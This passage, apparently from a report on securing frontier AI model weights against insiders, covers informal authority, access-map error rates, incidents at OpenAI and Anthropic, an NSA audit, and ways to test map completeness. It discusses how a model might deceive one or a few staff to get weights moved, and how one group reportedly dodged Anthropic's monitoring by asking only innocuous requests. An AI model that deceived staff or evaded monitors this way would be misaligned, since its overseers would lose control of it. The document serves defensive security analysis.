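Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain such knowledge without authorisation. Six are specific to know-how, including getting people to reveal it in conversation, learning it from former employees, and looking over somebody's shoulder. The report also describes five security levels, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. The first two consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. The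 top two could require isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

The ratings behind these lists come from 20 experts at a workshop in May 2025. The ratings are judgements about what is feasible rather than counts of what has happened. The report is also about theft and leakage, so it doesn't cover who can use know-how to direct the people with permissions.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means that fewer people should hold a complete insight, and only those who need it. This reduces the number of people who could leak the insight, but it also affects informal authority, because fewer people can notice that an instruction is wrong. If only Lena's team may see how the transfer software works, the engineers who approve transfers can't judge her commands. A developer that compartmentalises should therefore place at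 least one qualified checker inside each compartment, preferably one who doesn't report to the person being checked.

### Necessary people and sufficient people

Rare know-how can make a person necessary for an action, sufficient for it, or both. The single-employee argument depends only on sufficiency. Companies tend to notice when a person is necessary, because work stops when that person is away.

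Software engineers use the truck factor to measure how much a project depends on particular developers. It is the number who would have to disappear, for example by being hit by a truck, before the project was in serious trouble. A common way to estimate it is to take the record of who wrote which file and remove the most productive author, then the next, until fewer than half of the files still have a main author. Suppose a project has 1,000 files, each with a main author, and Lena is the main author of 400 and Ravi of 250. Removing Lena leaves 600 files with a main author, and removing Ravi as well leaves 350, so the truck factor is two.

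The estimate is rough because people can forget code they wrote and can understand code written by others. A coding agent that runs under a developer's account also makes it look as if she wrote files she may never have read.

The same idea applies to sensitive actions, where *b*(*a*) is the smallest number of people whose absence would leave nobody able to carry out action *a*. This differs from *k*(*a*), the size of the smallest sufficient group.

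| Who can move a checkpoint | Smallest sufficient group, *k* | Smallest number whose absence prevents it, *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of 12 readers | 2 | 11 |
| Any of seven administrators, alone | 1 | 7 |
| Two of 12 readers, with instructions from Lena that they check | 3 | 1 |
| Two of 12 readers, who run whatever Lena sends | 1 | 1 |

Lena is necessary in both of the last two rows, and the permissions are the same. The rows differ only in whether the readers check her instructions. A model would have to deceive three people if they do, but only one if they don't. A low truck factor therefore doesn't refute the two-person premise, but an analyst can use it to find where to ask whether anyone can check.

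Somebody who steals a training technique still needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to profit from it, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that somebody who steals weights can use the model immediately. A developer therefore can't count on tacit knowledge to protect a finished model. Tacit knowledge gives a little more protection when an outsider tries to modify a model or restart a complicated training run, because they might fail even with all the permissions.

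### How OpenAI's leaders received warnings about security

Informal authority also affects who sets the rules others follow. Accounts of how OpenAI's leaders responded to staff provide some evidence. Even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, employees had raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board, according to five people cited in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

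One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. According to Mediafax, OpenAI answered that the most sensitive projects are on separate systems with restricted access and that the shared code store doesn't contain the weights. If that is correct, the complaint concerns the spread of know-how more than direct access to models. Access to the code would still matter for the weights, because staff could find scripts like Ines's there.

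The best-documented warning is a memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager at OpenAI. After a hacker breached the company in 2023, he told the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to the memo, and another outlet reported that he was dismissed over an alleged leak to journalists. Colleagues who saw only the sequence of events might still have become more reluctant to write to the board.

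The board has the formal authority. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, thinks the most important is a duty on directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. Such a duty governs only how directors weigh what they know, so their real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, depends on whether warnings reach them and whether they investigate.

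By the autumn of 2026, a product executive was leading much of the practical security work at OpenAI. NDTV reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, had taken charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems and in August reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. An analyst going by job titles would probably have looked for this authority in the security department. Someone who controls engineers' time can get repairs done, but the arrangement also makes one person responsible for both launching products and securing the systems behind them, and those goals compete for the same staff.

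OpenAI also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and moved the work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* sets out the case that assessors on a central team are not the people closest to the models. The move brings assessors nearer to the information, but it may also put them under managers who want to release the product, which would leave them less free to object.

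Most of these accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may have left on bad terms. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company invests heavily in security against both insiders and outside attackers, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. The accounts are reasonable evidence that staff complained and that some felt unheard. They can't establish how seriously leaders took each complaint, and none of them shows that anyone used informal authority to get access to the model weights.

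### Finding out who is really asked

A developer can start with interviews. General questions about influence produce vague or tactful answers, so the interviewer should ask about particular occasions: "The last time you were unsure about a request for the weights, whom did you ask?" Suppose that nine of the 12 authorised readers name Omar. In 36 of the 66 possible pairs of readers, both members would turn to him, so more than half of two-person approvals could rest on his opinion.

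Interviews cost little, and people can decline to answer. But interviews tend to understate the influence of seniority, because few employees will tell their company that they are afraid to refuse a director. An interviewer from outside the reporting line who passes on only combined results will get franker answers. The interviewer should also ask people what they do when a rule gets in the way. New staff are useful here because they often remember learning customs that longer-serving colleagues no longer notice.

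Reconstructing past exceptions depends less on what people are willing to admit. The analyst picks events such as emergency copies, hurried releases and approvals outside working hours, and works out who first wanted each one, who understood it, and whether anybody objected. Comparing system logs with approval records is especially useful because it can reveal copies with no matching request. Each of these is either a customary exception or something more serious, and the developer needs to know about both. The method misses customs that leave normal-looking records, such as borrowing security keys, unless the analyst notices a discrepancy, such as an approval recorded under the name of somebody who was on holiday.

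Code-review records can show deference across many changes. For each author, an analyst can calculate how long reviewers take, how often they ask for revisions, and how often they reject a change. If reviewers approve Ines's changes in two minutes and everyone else's in 40, they may not be reading hers. Her changes may also be shorter and better, so the analyst has to compare changes of similar size and difficulty and read a sample. With her agreement, the analyst could also plant a few errors in her changes to see whether reviewers catch them.

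Message records could reveal more, for example that most approvals follow a private message from the same person. But they also contain complaints about managers, medical news and contacts with journalists or regulators. An employee who knows that the company analyses her messages may move to a private app, and the company then loses her trust and the data. The company can get much of the benefit by analysing only the times, senders and recipients of messages sent shortly before an approval, and it can delete the data afterwards. The results should not go to the managers whose influence they describe, since a manager could use them to find out who has raised concerns.

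An absence drill tests what the team does when Lena is unreachable for two days and a checkpoint has to be moved without her. If nobody can move it, she is necessary for that task. If the team moves it by switching off a safeguard, it has found a route that belongs in the access graph. The drill doesn't show whether Lena could direct the team on her own.

To measure how much rank influences approvers, the developer needs somebody to make an improper request. The chief scientist agrees to ask some approvers to copy the weights to an unapproved machine, with a harmless file in place of the weights, and a junior engineer makes the same request to other approvers. If approvers refuse the junior engineer 34 times out of 40 (85%) and the chief scientist 18 times out of 40 (45%), the difference of 40 percentage points is an estimate of the effect of the chief scientist's rank. Staff should know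 that such drills take place and that nobody will be punished for the result. Otherwise the drills will teach people to hide their mistakes.

Drills give more direct evidence than the other methods, but small samples limit what they can show. If approvers refuse all of 20 improper requests, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 refusals in a row. Approvers also become more careful once they have heard about the drills, which is good for security but makes the results look better than their usual behaviour.

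### The objection that influence can't be listed

A sceptic could object that this work would produce a list of influential people that is out of date as soon as it is finished. Influence varies by subject and from week to week, people often don't know whose opinion they are following, and a persuasive newcomer can gain influence quickly.

Much of this is true, and it limits what a developer can claim. A list of influential people, like a partial access graph, can disprove the two-person premise but can't confirm it, because an analyst who finds no one like Omar may have asked the wrong people.

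The developer can instead make a worst-case assumption about the reporting lines it has on record. The analyst assumes that every manager can obtain any approval from anyone who reports to them, and then recalculates *k*(*a*). If eight of the 12 readers work for the head of training and four for the head of infrastructure, either manager can obtain two approvals alone, so *k* = 1. If the system accepts only approvals from different departments, the number of usable pairs falls from 66 to 32, and neither manager can obtain both approvals alone.

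Under this assumption, the executive above both managers can still secure both approvals, and some executive always will be able to as long as every approver ultimately reports to the same person. For the most dangerous actions, one approver would have to be someone that executive can't dismiss or promote, such as a security officer appointed by the board. Both approvers could still trust Omar, but the approval system can refuse unapproved destinations whatever anyone says.

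## How far real access departs from the documented map

Unlisted permissions, service accounts, unreviewed changes and informal practice can all make a documented map wrong. A developer could find out how wrong its own map is by measuring two error rates, one for access the map omits and one for outdated entries. No frontier developer appears to have published either rate. The public evidence consists of security incidents, staff complaints and, outside the industry, an audit of an intelligence agency that could not say how many privileged users it had.

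### Two error rates

For a given action, let *E* be the set of people with effective access, *D* the set of people the documented map lists, and *N* the set of people who need the access for their work. The omission rate is the share of effective access that is missing from the map:

omission rate = (number of people in *E* but not in *D*) / |*E*|

The excess rate is the share of documented access that no longer exists or that its holder doesn't need:

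excess rate = (number of people in *D* but not in both *E* and *N*) / |*D*|

In the earlier example, 79 people had a route to the weights, but the map listed only 12 readers. The omission rate was therefore 85% (67 of 79). If three of the 12 readers no longer needed the weights, the excess rate would be 25%.

A low omission rate is not enough for the single-employee argument, as some variations on that example show.

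| Situation | People with a route | Missing from the map | Omission rate | Smallest sufficient group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 79 | 67 | 85% | 1 |
| Identity changes need two administrators, and nobody can skip a pipeline review | 79 | 67 | 85% | 2 |
| Same repairs and an updated map, except for one unlisted administrator who can still act alone | 79 | 1 | 1% | 1 |

The repairs make the two-person premise true, although the map is as incomplete as before. A map that is 99% complete can still omit the one person who makes the premise false. A developer should therefore report both the omission rate and how many of the omitted people can act alone, a number that must be zero for the single-employee argument to hold.

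Excess entries are less dangerous because they can't make the smallest sufficient group look larger than it is. A model could still deceive an engineer who holds a permission she doesn't need, but the analyst has already counted her.

The excess rate is also easier to measure. The developer can check whether each permission on the map still works and ask its owner whether anyone needs it. The omission rate depends on all effective access, including routes nobody has found. In the same example, an analyst who found only the four identity administrators would report that 4 of 16 people were missing from the map, or 25%. A colleague who also found the engineers and administrators with control of the release pipeline would report 85%. The less thorough search produces the lower rate, so an omission rate means little unless the developer also describes how it searched.

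Developers' public statements about insiders contain no such measurements. When Anthropic filed for an IPO in October 2026, it warned investors that insiders with access to its systems could be a threat, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It mentioned people taking jobs under false identities and employees being pressured to share data. OpenAI uses its models to find excessive permissions in its systems. A count of these would be a useful start, but the company's account of the search, which Help Net Security summarised, does not give one.

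### Four things an intruder can reach

For mapping authority, it matters which of four things an intruder at an AI company reached, but news reports often describe any break-in as a threat to the company's models.

| Access to | What it allows | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Running or modifying the model anywhere | Nothing, once somebody has a copy |
| A running model | Using the model within the limits of the service | All further use |
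| Code | Learning how the systems work, and changing them if the permission includes writing | Further reading and most changes, but not what the intruder has learned |
| Information | Learning about plans, techniques and the people who hold permissions | Further reading only |

Code and information can help somebody reach the weights. A script may show which service account reads them, and a chat channel may show who approves requests. But a developer could map access to its weights accurately and access to its chat channels poorly, so an error in one map is only weak evidence of an error in the other.

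### OpenAI's shared code and internal tools

The complaint about how much of OpenAI's code its staff could see stems from how the company stored it. According to the November 2026 Reuters report that NDTV published, OpenAI kept most of the code in one shared repository, or monorepo. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, though the company and one of Reuters' sources said it has since restricted access to sensitive work. The monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search it.

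These accounts are fairly strong evidence of wide access to code and information, but they don't show that OpenAI's map was wrong. If the company had recorded that all its engineers could read the monorepo, the omission rate for that access would be zero, and the complaint would be that the access was too broad. OpenAI replied that it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. If that is accurate, the problem is limited to code and information.

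Earlier reporting gives that reply some support. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI strictly separated code, data and even conversations about its o1 model between teams. The company had also isolated parts of its infrastructure from outside networks and adopted a policy of refusing internet connections by default. OpenAI could have closed off its newest projects while leaving older code in the monorepo, so the two reports don't necessarily conflict. But a policy doesn't show what access exists in practice. If the internet policy covered the research environment, effective access went beyond it in July 2026, when agents reached the internet from there.

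The complaint about internal tools is more relevant to the omission rate. Each change that researchers made without a security check could have opened a route missing from the map, as Ines's script did. The practice Reuters' sources described makes omissions likely, but Reuters did not report that any particular change had exposed the weights. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly.

A test by outsiders gives firmer evidence that the documented map is incomplete. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and some internal systems, including the monorepo. They started with a malicious image on OpenAI's public developer forum and reached the code in less than 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). They spent under $3,000 on AI use, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.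 No list of authorised readers would have included users of a public forum. The case shows one undocumented route to code, through employees' accounts, but it does not show a route to weights.

Independent researchers also told the *New York Times* that they had found flaws that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have let them see its code. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their findings, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The company says it acted immediately on flaws raised by independent researchers. The researchers who spoke to the *Times* may include the Hacktron team, so the two reports can't safely be counted as separate cases.

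### Claude Mythos Preview and a vendor's staff

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that unauthorised people were regularly using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it can find and exploit software flaws. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, the unauthorised users belonged to a group interested in unreleased AI models. One person involved had permission to use Anthropic's models to do evaluation work for another company.

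The group also had to find the model, and guessed its online location from the naming patterns of earlier Anthropic models, helped by details from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that works with AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a worker at a contractor who got into the model's protected environment and then opened it to colleagues. The two accounts give the worker somewhat different roles, but in both, one person's authorised access helped several unauthorised people use the model.

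Anthropic's map might have listed the contractor, or even the worker, but it could not have listed the others, who gained the ability to run the model. If Tom's Hardware is right, the worker had also in effect taken another of the eight sensitive actions, granting access, without permission. A map that lists a whole company as one principal can go wrong in this way, because the entry may be correct without showing how many people are behind it. A guessable address would also matter much less if the service checked each user against a list of named people.

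Logs might not have exposed the group quickly. Its members reportedly avoided questions about cyber security and asked for simple things such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. A monitor for dangerous requests would not flag these. A check for unfamiliar devices or too many users on one account would be more likely to detect the group.

There is reasonably good evidence that a group used Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval. Bloomberg cited documentation and a person familiar with the matter, and the group claimed to have accessed other unreleased models before. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence that the access went further. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights, since using a model through a vendor's connection doesn't give the user a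 copy of it.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In early October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried for several days without success and then deployed AI agents, which gained access within 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in third-party software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration.

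Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. Cathedral says it also found routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic says nobody reached its source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

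Inc. Russia's summary of the original *Washington Post* report gives more of Anthropic's account. The company's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic closed the access the same day. It disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the flaws were fixed, and found no sign that anyone else had used them. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum.

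Both companies have reasons to describe the incident in their own favour. Cathedral sells cyber security to the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising, as Infobae points out. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings for the *Post* and considered them serious. His view is useful because he works for neither company, but he was reviewing Cathedral's report.

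The incident does establish that effective access to Anthropic's internal information depended partly on its suppliers. An access graph built only from Anthropic's own settings would have shown who could read a salary record but missed the flaw in the supplier's program. The evidence about Slack is weaker because it comes from Cathedral.

The evidence doesn't support Infobae's conclusion that the intrusion, Hacktron's, and the case of the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder all ran into stronger protection around the models. Infobae also reports that nobody came near a model, so the three cases don't show how strong that protection is. Cathedral's researchers spent days failing to break Anthropic's own software, which is modest evidence in Anthropic's favour. But an outsider would also want to know which IT systems the agents entered, because a system that manages accounts could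 be a step towards the weights, while one that tracks laptops probably would not be.

### The NSA's missing count of privileged users

The most informative audit comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems. The agency responded with 40 security measures called the Secure-the-Net initiatives. In June 2015, it told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of them.

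The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) was the independent check that Congress wanted. From January to July 2016, auditors examined the seven initiatives that they thought mattered most for privileged access and insider threats. They visited four sites, interviewed privileged users, read policies and logs, and tested some controls themselves. They judged that the NSA had carried out two initiatives effectively, two partially and three ineffectively.

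Before the initiatives began, the agency did not know how many people had privileged access. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. The agency had nevertheless reported a number to the Director of National Intelligence in June 2013, but could not support it with records.

The agency also kept its list of data transfer agents by hand. These are the staff it authorises to move data on removable media such as USB drives, and they are the closest equivalent to people who can copy weights. The file became corrupted in the months before the breach. Officials later estimated how many agents there had been but acknowledged that they could not substantiate the figure.

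The agency then tried to establish both numbers by making people reapply. In the summer of 2013 it removed privileged access from one group of users and asked them to justify getting it back, but did not do this with the other privileged users. In January 2014 it required anyone who wanted to be a data transfer agent to submit a new request. It recorded both reductions as complete, although the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the numbers rose steadily afterwards.

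Without a reliable first count, an agency can't tell whether access has shrunk. Suppose it guesses that it has 1,000 transfer agents, asks everyone to apply again and receives 700 requests. It could report a reduction of 300, but if the true number had been 600, it would now have more applicants than it had agents before. The NSA's deputy chief information officer said the exercise was meant to improve how the agency vetted transfer agents, not to reduce their number, although reducing it was the initiative's stated purpose.

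Making people reapply for access is still a good way to find excess permissions, because those that nobody requests are probably unnecessary, but it is poor at finding access that was never listed. Someone like Ines, whose route to the weights is on no list, would keep it and have no reason to apply.

The auditors also found a gap in the agency's two-person rule for access to its data centres and machine rooms. At three of the four sites, they saw unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment inside, so someone allowed in for one job could have reached equipment unrelated to it.

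The government released a censored version of the audit in June 2017 after a freedom of information request (Government Executive, 2017). It omits the numbers of users, so nobody outside the government can calculate either error rate from it. Even the full version would probably not be enough, because the auditors looked at how many people held recognised kinds of access and did not set out to trace every route through scripts and service accounts. They also chose the four sites by judgement, not at random, so their findings may not hold for the whole agency.

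The agency considered its progress a "good news story". It said that it had acted urgently after the breach, that its needs changed daily and that no measure could eliminate insider threats. The auditors accepted that it had worked under pressure, but not that this excused its lack of a plan for measuring progress. They also credited it with counting its system administrators after the breach and with introducing a new system that sorts administrators into tiers by the access they need.

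A later audit suggests that keeping an inventory remained difficult. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017) recommended that the NSA identify all devices and desktop computers connected to its network, and confirm the number and location of its enclaves, which are groups of devices separated from other networks. When the audit appeared that December, the agency had agreed to the work on enclaves, but the auditors still listed the recommendations on devices and desktop computers as unresolved, meaning that the agency had not agreed to them or had not proposed adequate steps. The government removed most of the findings from the public version, so it is unclear how many devices were missing from the records.

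### What carries over to AI developers

The NSA could not count its privileged users, but it was relying on a spreadsheet that someone updated by hand. An AI developer whose systems run in the cloud can export its accounts and permissions automatically and could produce a count overnight, so the NSA's failure doesn't show that an AI company a few years old would fail too. With either method, though, an organization risks reporting that access has fallen without having a reliable earlier figure.

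Fast growth makes it harder to keep the map accurate. New staff need permissions at once, teams split and merge, and engineers build tools before anyone decides who owns them. Joshua Saxe, who runs technology at a security firm, told the *New York Times* that OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a laboratory that had grown so quickly and focused on beating competitors. According to DT Next, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast to meet release dates. The same pressure could lead a manager to postpone an access review. This is a reason to expect more errors at AI developers than at slower organisations with similar tools, though it doesn't show how many more.

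Research culture especially affects the excess rate. NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open culture because it attracts researchers and can lead to breakthroughs. A researcher may have no need for another team's code today but find a useful idea in it next month. Reviewers would disagree about whether to count her access as excess, so two companies with identical permissions could publish very different excess rates. The companies would have to agree on what counts as need before anyone compared their rates. Reviewers would disagree much less about access to weights, because few researchers get ideas from copying a checkpoint.

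The public record of incidents is also selective. In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. Executives told the staff and the board that spring but did not inform the public or the FBI, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and appeared to be a private individual. The public learned of the incident more than a year later. Two people familiar with it said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. Still, the delay shows that a company can keep an access-control failure to itself for reasons that sound reasonable.

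Other failures may never reach the company's managers. Outside researchers can earn rewards and build reputations by reporting flaws, so routes in from the internet are fairly likely to become public. But an engineer who discovers that she can copy a checkpoint without approval may tell only a colleague, or keep quiet because the shortcut is useful. The single-employee argument depends on these internal routes, which are mostly missing from the published cases.

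The evidence is also biased in the other direction. Security firms publicise their successes but seldom their failures, and access reviews that find nothing wrong don't make the news. Dividing the known incidents by the number of AI developers would therefore produce a meaningless rate. A usable rate would need to include the employees, vendors and systems that reviewers examined without finding a problem.

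A rise in reported flaws would be hard to interpret. According to Mediafax, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would work with Cathedral to test its defences and would more than quadruple its rewards for critical findings, with up to $172,000 for exceptional ones. The larger rewards will lead more people to look for flaws, and they will probably find more even if OpenAI's security improves.

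## Testing whether the map is complete

A developer can't calculate the omission rate by rereading its map, because the rate depends on routes nobody has found. It has to test the map against other evidence. It can match logs to the listed routes, compare the results of two separate searches, plant unlisted grants and check whether they appear in the inventory, or ask an independent team to look for a route the map omits, though each of these tests misses some kinds of gap.

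### Evidence from outside the map

Suppose a developer exports the settings of 20 systems, builds an access graph from them, and uses the graph to write the map. A month later, an auditor repeats the export from the same 20 systems and gets the same map. The match shows that nobody made a mistake in the calculation. But if a copy of the weights sits on a twenty-first system, both maps omit it, and repeating the export from the same 20 systems won't reveal it.

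Accountants have the same difficulty when they check that a company's books record all of its sales. In December 2023, ACCA, a professional body for accountants, listed common faults in its members' audits. Some auditors had picked their samples from sales already in the books. Others had only checked that invoice numbers ran in sequence, which shows only that the accounting system numbers invoices correctly. ACCA advises starting with sales orders or till rolls and looking for each one in the books, because the test is meant to find sales that the books leave out.

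Managers' assurances don't solve the problem either. *The Auditor's Consideration of the Completeness Assertion*, a 1986 interpretation, says that managers' written statements are not enough evidence of completeness, even combined with the auditor's assessment of the company's controls. It suggests testing related populations, meaning other records that should agree with the books. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, withdrew the interpretation for fiscal years starting from December 2010.

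The storage bill is one such record for weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A developer can add up the storage it uses and look for large amounts that don't correspond to any listed copy. At OpenAI, this check might have turned up the little-used checkpoint that staff found six days after they reported that the weights were locked down. The check would not reveal a copy on somebody else's machines.

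### Matching logs to listed routes

Log reconciliation starts with the records of every system that stores, decrypts, copies or runs the weights. For each recorded access, the analyst identifies the account, the action and the copy, works out who or what started it, and checks whether the map, as it stood that day, shows a route that allowed it. If it doesn't, either the map is missing a route or the logs are wrong.

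The analyst has to match every step of the route, not just the last. When Ines's script copies the weights, the storage log shows only the test account, which is allowed to read them. The access looks normal unless the analyst also checks who last changed the script.

| Logged access | What the map lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training engineer reads a checkpoint after a colleague approves | Readers with a second person's approval | Match |
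| Test account copies the finished model after Ines edits the script | Test account may read; nothing about editing the script | Omission |
| Storage engineer copies a backup to a test machine | Storage engineers may copy backups to restore data | Match, but the destination needs explaining |
| Account with no known owner reads a checkpoint | Nothing | Omission, or a mislabelled account |

Software has done much of this matching at a hospital system. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) took a log of more than 4.5 million accesses to patient records at the University of Michigan Health System and looked for the reason behind each access in the hospital's other data. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, for example, that would explain why he opened her record. Their software discovered common types of explanation, which together covered over 94% of accesses.

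As many as 270,000 accesses could still remain unexplained, far too many to investigate by hand. An explanation also doesn't prove that an access was proper. One of their examples explains an access by the same user's earlier access to the same record, so somebody who once looked improperly would have an explanation the next time. A developer should therefore not treat past use as a reason for present use.

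The main weakness of this test is that it misses routes nobody has used. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) similarly points out that software inferring permissions from request logs misses parts of a program that nothing has triggered. In the earlier example of 79 people, seven administrators could each reach the weights without anyone else's help. If none of them had ever done so, the logs would match even a map that omitted their access. A deceived employee might be the first person to use such a route.

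An analyst can estimate the share of accesses that use routes not yet in the log by adapting a method that *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) applies to software bugs. The method divides the number of bugs that appear exactly once in a sample by the total number of encounters. If 2,000 logged accesses include six routes that each appear once, about 6/2,000, or 0.3%, of accesses use routes not yet in the log. In simulations with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%. But it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the samples, so a single estimate can easily be too low. The estimate also doesn't account for routes that nobody uses, however dangerous they are.

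The logs may also be missing. Reading a file from AWS storage counts as a "data event", which AWS doesn't record unless the customer turns on logging and pays extra. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that the equivalent logs are off by default for every service except BigQuery, its data-analysis product, because they can become very large. A developer that never changed these settings might have detailed records of who edited permissions but none of who read the weights.

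Even good logs cover a limited period. The event history in AWS's logging service goes back 90 days, so it may miss an emergency account that is rarely used. A separate AWS tool covers at least 400 days and shows when each account last used a service. It can help the developer find listed permissions that nobody uses, but it won't show whether someone read a particular file. It also omits access granted by rules attached to the storage itself, and doesn't track PassRole, the permission that lets an engineer assign a role to a program.

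### Estimating what two searches both missed

Two teams that search separately can estimate how many routes neither has found by using capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a later catch carry marks. If most do, the population is probably not much larger than the number already marked.

Suppose that a settings team looks for routes in exported permissions and finds 60. A code team, which hasn't seen those results, reads scripts and operating instructions and finds 50. Both lists contain 40 of the same routes. If the code team was equally likely to find any route, it should have found the same share of the settings team's routes as of all *N* routes:

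40/60 = 50/*N*, so *N* = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together the teams know of 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 routes, counting the shared 40 once, so about five of the estimated 75 are missing. The teams' detection rates lead to the same result. The settings team found 40 of the code team's 50 routes, so it misses about a fifth. The code team found 40 of the settings team's 60, so it misses about a third. Together they should miss 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/15 of all routes, which is five out of 75.

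The result is uncertain even if the method's assumptions hold. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends giving a range instead of a single number. For the two teams, a standard 95% interval runs from about 69 to 81 routes. The teams have already found 70, so between zero and about 11 could be missing.

With small numbers, the basic formula also tends to be biased, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes, and analysts often use Chapman's correction instead:

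*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each search found and *m* is the number they share. The correction barely changes the example, from 75 to 74.9. If the teams had found six and five routes with one in common, it would lower the estimate from 30 to 20.

Statistical bias matters less than blind spots that both teams share. Suppose there are 95 routes, and 20 of them pass through a cloud account that neither team knows about. The teams still find 60 and 50 routes, with 40 in common, and the formula still gives a total of 75. Together they have missed 25 routes, and the estimate would be the same if they had missed 250.

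A milder version occurs whenever some routes are harder to find than others. Suppose each team independently finds 90% of 100 easy routes and 20% of 100 hard ones. Each finds 110 routes, and both find the same 81 easy and four hard ones, or 85 in total. The estimate is 110 × 110 / 85, or about 142. Together the teams know of 135 routes, so they would conclude that about seven are missing, when the real number is 65.

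The US census may provide an example. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Detailed Coverage Estimates for the 2020 Census Released Today* (2022) used this method at national scale to check the census count, matching a sample survey to the census results. The Bureau also made a separate estimate from records such as births, deaths and migration. For children under five, the estimated undercount was 2.79% using the survey and 5.4% using the records, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census*. The survey covered only households, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. But one would expect the survey estimate to be lower if parents who left a baby off the census form also failed to mention the baby in the survey.

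Searches that are too specialised cause the opposite error. If the settings team looks mainly at groups and the code team mainly at scripts, they will find few of the same routes and the estimate will be too high. It will also be too high if one team lists "release engineers" as one route and the other lists 60 people separately, because the lists will appear to overlap less than they do. A developer checking a safety claim should prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low, and can reduce the error by deciding beforehand what counts as one route.

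### How the estimate performed in software inspection

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on a similar problem, estimating how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who had separately inspected requirements documents whose defects the researchers knew. One document, for a cash machine, was 17 pages long and had 29 defects. For each document, the researchers formed every possible group of inspectors and compared each group's estimate with the actual number of defects.

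The estimates were generally too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the best version's median error was over 27%. The researchers recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. With four or more inspectors, models of this kind had a median error between 5% and 16%. If an estimate of 75 routes were 16% too low, the true total would be 89, and 19 routes would be missing instead of five.

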